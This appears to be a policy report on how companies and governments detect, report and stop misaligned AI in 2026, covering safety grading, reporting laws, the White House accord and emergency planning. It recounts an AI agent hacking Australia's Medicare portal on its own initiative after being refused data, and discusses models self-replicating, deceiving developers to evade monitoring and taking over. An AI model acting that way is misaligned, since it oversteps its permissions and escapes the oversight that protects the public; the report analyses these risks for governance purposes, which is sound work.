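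Amodei wants legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, and embedded evaluators, limit AI that improves itself, and block models whose safeguards are inadequate for their capabilities. Both men run companies that would prefer their rivals to face the same costs. This is only a weak objection to the proposals, because a rule that applied to every company would remove the main reason Anthropic gave for dropping its pledge to pause.

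### How outsiders grade the companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, publishes an AI Safety Index twice a year. For the latest edition, from July 2026, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. The graders used public information and the companies' survey answers.

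According to Seoul Shinmun's *"AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴"* (2026), Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had recently weakened or dropped internal red lines at which they would have stopped development, and warned that this pushes other companies to lower their standards.

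No company got an A in any category. On existential safety, the report acknowledged "constructive attempts" but judged the efforts of all nine companies "entirely inadequate", according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. That judgement mainly concerns whether companies trying to build AI as capable as people have a credible way to keep it under control.

Mistral, which came last, objected that the method is built around restricting access and so doesn't suit a company that releases models anyone can download and modify. But such models still pose a danger, because people can remove their safeguards and the developer can't recall them.

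The method has other limits. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek didn't answer the survey, and a company that does careful work in private will score worse than one that publishes the same work. Grades also combine policies with practice, and a C+ doesn't measure how likely a company is to stop a dangerous model. Experts chosen by a group that campaigns on extreme risks may also grade harshly.

The finding about red lines doesn't depend on the grading, because anyone can compare the old and new policies. But the institute released the index on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began, so its grades don't account for that summer's failures or the pauses and new monitoring that followed.

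## What governments plan to do about misaligned systems

If a company overlooks a failure in its own AI, or knows about it and carries on, only a government can overrule the company. Officials need the legal power to do that, but they also have to detect the failure or hear about it in time, and then limit and repair the damage. They will probably be slow at these tasks if they have never practised them.

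The table shows who held each function in December 2026.

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a failure | Developers; federal testing is voluntary | Developers; the European Commission can also test models | Developers; the AI Security Institute tests models if companies agree | Developers; regulators assess services for the public |
| Being told of it | California's emergency office, and New York from 2027; no federal duty for AI as such | The Commission's AI Office | No duty for AI as such | The internet regulator, for cyber incidents |
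| Power to stop it | No general power; export controls can cut off foreigners | The Commission, for models on the EU market | No specific power; ministers have general emergency powers | Regulators can suspend public services |
| Responding and recovering | Existing cyber and emergency agencies | Mostly member states | Existing cyber and emergency agencies | The state emergency system, which covers AI incidents |
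| Rehearsing | Cyber exercises with AI companies in 2024 | General cyber exercises | General cyber exercises | General cyber drills |

All four depend on developers to notice a failure, because the systems usually run on computers the developers own or rent. A case from Australia shows how long it can take to notice one.

### The break-in at the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The breach may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government site, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament in November.

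OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal model without the usual safeguards of the company's public ones, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then turned to the Medicare statistics portal, which publishes totals for health spending and drug subsidies. It found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password, read parts of some internal files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

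After an OpenAI agent breached an Australian health department website, Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, compared the data to something behind a fence that wasn't particularly high, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). He was worried because the agent broke in without being told to.

| Event | Date in Australia | Days since the previous event |
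|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks in | 19 June | |
| OpenAI has a record of the breach | 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 10 September | 29 |
| Agency staff notice the email | 11 September | 1 |
| The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 15 September | 4 |
| The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute hear about it | 19 September | 4 |

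Of these 92 days, 83 passed before OpenAI contacted the government. The government's own systems never detected the intrusion. OpenAI found it only by reviewing billions of past test and training runs.

The message then went to a public inbox for tip-offs about security flaws. Staff checked the inbox once a day and it attracted hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The agency rated the incident as low impact. None of the data was very sensitive, so the rating is fair on that measure alone, but an agent that hacks a server after meeting a refusal is a serious sign of misalignment whatever it finds there. Staff handled the breach as an ordinary software flaw, so nobody contacted Australia's AI Safety Institute until an employee in a minister's office suggested it. The employee wrote that the office "will get asked when they were advised".

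The agency's head of security also planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without the agency's agreement. Keeping a flaw secret until engineers have fixed it is normal practice. If the secrecy continues after that, other governments whose websites have the same weakness don't get a warning.

Australia could switch off its own portal but had no way to switch off the agent or inspect the company that ran it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to Sam Altman, set up a taskforce and asked investigators to consider criminal charges. Charges may be hard to bring if the offence requires intent and no person meant to break in. The government plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

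### Who has to be told, and when

California has the most important American law on reporting. SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer that discovers a "critical safety incident" has 15 days to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count:

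- Someone steals, changes or gets into a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The law defines such a risk, roughly, as one of a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
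- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The Medicare breach probably wouldn't have counted even if it had happened in California. It injured nobody and did little damage, and the barriers the agent got around belonged to an Australian agency, not to OpenAI. The most informative warnings about misalignment may be harmless incidents like this one, and a law that applies only after someone is injured will miss many of them.

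SB 53 partly makes up for this by covering models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must regularly send the emergency office a summary of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is small for a company with billions in revenue. The law gives neither the office nor the attorney general the power to halt a model.

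New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office inside the state's financial regulator to receive the reports. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois will require audits from 2028. Audits could find a gap in a company's monitoring before an AI agent exploits it, whereas a reporting rule applies only after an incident.

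In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which most of the leading developers have signed, sets deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. Developers that don't follow the code must still show that they comply with the Act's reporting requirement in some other way.

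All these deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident. In the Medicare case, California's 15-day deadline would have shortened the 92 days by 14, and New York's 72-hour deadline would have shortened them by 26. Neither would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed. Faster reporting therefore helps much less than better monitoring, unless the law also requires developers to check what their agents have been doing.

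### Who can order a stop

Outside China, the European Commission has the broadest legal power over AI models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from the developer. If those aren't enough, or if it suspects an EU-wide risk, it can test the model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these measures requests, but a developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

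The power has two gaps. Models that were on the market before August 2025 don't have to comply with the Act until August 2027. More importantly, withdrawing a model from the market only stops the developer from supplying it to others. The Act largely exempts research on models that are not yet on the market, so the Commission would have trouble stopping an American company from running an unreleased model in an American data centre. The agent in the Medicare case was an internal model of this kind.

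China's rules leave a similar gap. Its internet regulator can order a company to suspend a generative AI service, but the 2023 rules exclude systems that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public. Chinese authorities have plenty of informal power over companies, so they could probably stop an internal model as well.

Britain has no law on frontier models. The AI Security Institute has some of the most skilled testers in any government, but it needs companies' permission to test their models and can't order them to change anything. In a grave emergency, ministers could make regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act, which lapse after 30 days unless ministers make them again. Ministers could use these to shut down a British data centre, but most of the models that might cause the emergency run abroad.

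The United States has jurisdiction over the leading AI companies, but no federal law gives officials a general power to halt a dangerous model. In June they used export controls, which were meant for another purpose. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the government issued a directive on 12 June suspending all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Export controls cover foreigners' access to sensitive technology inside the United States as well as goods that cross the border.

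The directive shows that the government can act against a particular model without waiting for Congress. But it came after the models' release, and it restricted who could use them but not what they could do, so Americans could keep using them. That makes sense as a response to the risk of misuse by a rival country, but limiting a misaligned model to American users doesn't make it safe. To stop a company from running such a model at all, officials would need a different legal basis, and they would be looking for one during an emergency.

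Just before the directive, the institute had asked its panel when the United States, Britain or the EU would first restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance that this would happen by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Experts who expected it early cited the Commission's new powers. Others expected it later because they thought that companies would hold back dangerous models themselves, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company may release it.

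### The White House accord

In June, President Trump also ordered officials to set up a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 29 September he and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general.) Each company agreed to four layers of control:

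1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned, and that keep them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The accord is unusual in covering misalignment directly, and its language about hacking closely matches the summer's incidents. But it isn't a law, and the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) says only that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later. Reports go to the company's own board, so the government may never see them. The four layers don't specify any finding that would require a company to stop training or withdraw a model.

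There is also no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Each company picks its own auditor and method. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but those auditors follow legal standards and answer to a regulator that can punish them. AI auditors under the accord have no such standards or regulator, and a company that disliked its auditor's findings could hire another.

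The companies set dates for some of this when they met members of Trump's AI task force on 3 December. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they agreed to form the internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will "aim" to have the board committees meet by the same date. The auditors will be hired up to a month before the standards they are supposed to check are ready. The auditors could help write the standards, but they would then be judging their own work.

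A new body, the Super Intelligence Force, is responsible for federal coordination. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that Trump put Clayton in charge of it on 4 October. The force is supposed to consult companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumer groups and religious organisations, and to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by around 1 February 2027. Its stated purpose is to keep the United States ahead in AI. Coordination between agencies is useful in an emergency, but the force has no published power to give orders to a company.

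The Justice Department has set up its own task force, which The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes as a way to organise prosecutions and protect American technology. It targets foreign states, criminals and fraudsters who misuse AI, and an agent that breaks into a computer on its own initiative fits none of those categories. It also absorbs a January 2026 task force set up to challenge state AI laws in court. If a challenge to SB 53 or the RAISE Act succeeded, the United States would lose its main binding rules on reporting. The voluntary accord would not replace them, because it doesn't require companies to report incidents to anyone outside.

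### A hotline without an operator

An AI agent that breaks into another country's systems could be mistaken for an attack by the government of the country it came from. In September, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and to hold regular talks about AI's risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical statements. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

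Neither text defines an incident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked whether a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash would qualify, and who would staff each end of the line. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who deals with China on AI, wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. But two days before the leaders met again, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

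Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement after the talks included this agreement. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" but did not say what they would be or when they would apply (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). The questions about the channel remain open after both announcements, and the two leaders have another chance to settle them at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

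The talks still matter. Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Governments that agree on that goal have a reason to finish the details. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks a grand bargain or an arms-control treaty for AI is far less likely.

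Even with a fully staffed hotline, Washington can't warn Beijing about an American agent until the company that built it has noticed the problem and told Washington. In the Medicare case, that would have taken 83 days if OpenAI had informed its own government as slowly as it informed Australia's, and no AI-specific federal law would have required it to report at all. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that it was responsible. If the target had been a Chinese power company, an American official answering the hotline before OpenAI knew might honestly have denied any American involvement, and the later correction would have been hard to believe.

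### Proposals and exercises

Researchers have written about this kind of emergency for several years. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examined whether the US government could detect and respond to sudden threats from AI, and included loss of control as one of its three scenarios. It borrowed methods from counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, where officials also prepare for threats without knowing their form or timing.

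*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), recommends better protection for model weights and training methods, and a stronger safety culture in governments and companies. Securing the weights helps keep thieves from stealing a model. It also makes it harder for a model to copy itself to a computer outside its developer's control, where the developer could no longer switch it off.

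Emergency plans need triggers, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a scale with five warning levels. At level 0, nobody has seen signs of loss of control. At level 1, signs appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 means isolated incidents in systems already in use, or several research findings that point to the same problem. Officials could use such a scale to agree beforehand on how to respond at each level, as they do with storm warnings.

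The Medicare breach shows that the levels need work, because what the agent could reach mattered more than where it was running. It ran in OpenAI's research environment, which suggests level 1, but it changed something on a real government server, which seems at least as serious as level 2.

China has gone furthest in putting AI into its ordinary emergency planning. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China classes AI security incidents with natural disasters, which places them in a system that already has staff and a chain of command. In September 2025, a national standards committee also issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI services. The guide covers services that people use openly, so it may be of limited help with an unreleased model that is hiding what it does.

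Loss of control is also getting more attention in laws and policy documents elsewhere. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) finds references to it in SB 53, the EU's code of practice and a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. None of these assigns the practical work of responding. If a model copied itself to rented computers in several countries, someone would have to identify the copies, get cloud companies to close the accounts, change stolen passwords, and restore damaged systems from clean backups. Cybersecurity agencies know how to do most of this for ordinary malware, but they would need the developer's help to recognise a running copy of its model, and legal authority to search private data centres for one.

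It also isn't clear which legal measures would reduce the danger most. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 American experts in several rounds because there was so little evidence on effectiveness. Expert opinion can narrow the list of measures, but a drill would better test whether an agency can do its part.

The closest thing to an official rehearsal for a misaligned AI was a pair of tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a made-up crisis without touching real systems. The American cybersecurity agency CISA ran them with AI companies in 2024 to practise sharing information about security incidents that involve AI. CISA then published a playbook based on what it learned, which relies on companies to share information voluntarily. The playbook mostly covers people who attack or misuse AI systems,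 though companies and the government would need to make many of the same phone calls if the attacker were an AI.

RAND runs more ambitious exercises called "Day After AGI". Participants play the senior officials of the National Security Council and recommend a response to an acute crisis that also signals a change in what AI can do. Such a game is cheap to run and can show where officials disagree or lack a legal power. But these are RAND's exercises, not the government's, and a former official who has played the national security adviser doesn't know what the current adviser would do. The exercises also leave out the lower ranks, so they wouldn't test something like the inbox where the Australian government's delay began.

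### Failures that leave no time

The most serious objection to emergency planning is that the worst failures, such as a takeover by an AI that had behaved well until then, may be over before anyone can respond. Speed would be a problem even with a less capable system. If a model spread to new computers and the number of copies doubled every six hours, one copy would become 65,536 (2¹⁶) in the four days that Services Australia needed to confirm a flaw and close one website. A response within an hour would face only one copy. The doubling time is hypothetical, and a large model would soon run short of suitable chips, but a response that starts with an email to a public inbox could be too slow to stop anything that spreads like this.

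*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) accounts for this objection by separating cases in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. If control can't be regained, planning a response is pointless, and the money should go into resilience beforehand, especially into reducing the number of systems an AI could attack. Closing the hole in the Medicare portal in May, for example, would have stopped the agent without anyone having to notice it.

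Defenders of response planning answer that smaller failures are much more likely and that people can contain them. The incidents of 2026 support this. Australian officials were slow, but they closed the portal, checked the logs and moved the data somewhere safer, and the agent did no lasting damage. Jackson (2026) writes in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that damaging incidents may become a permanent part of life with AI, and that, if they do, the countries that recover well will also benefit most from the technology.

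But less likely failures may matter more. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 62% chance of a smaller disaster by 2050. If such a disaster killed 50 people, the expected toll would be 31 deaths. The median forecast for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity was 1% even with slow AI progress, which is an expected toll of about eight million. If the large catastrophe is the main concern, the lives saved in small incidents can't justify much of the spending on their own.

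The better argument for preparing is that small failures are the only chance to practise for large ones. A government that investigates a harmless break-in learns whom to call and which powers it lacks, and it may also find a training fault that would be disastrous in a stronger model. The value of this practice depends on what the government changes afterwards. Australia's planned law could require companies to monitor internal agents and report break-ins that injure nobody, which would deal with most of what went wrong there. If the law copies SB 53's definition of an incident, the next case in which an agent gets past weak security may also go unreported.

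To respond to fast failures, officials would also have to decide in advance who may disconnect a data centre and on what evidence, and let automatic systems take the first steps, because they can't draft a legal order while copies of an AI system are spreading. This could lead to damaging false alarms, and a government could use its emergency powers against a company it dislikes. Requiring a judge to review each shutdown within a day or two would limit that abuse without slowing the response in the first hour. Officials have good reason to act as if a failure can still be contained, since nobody will know in that hour whether it can.
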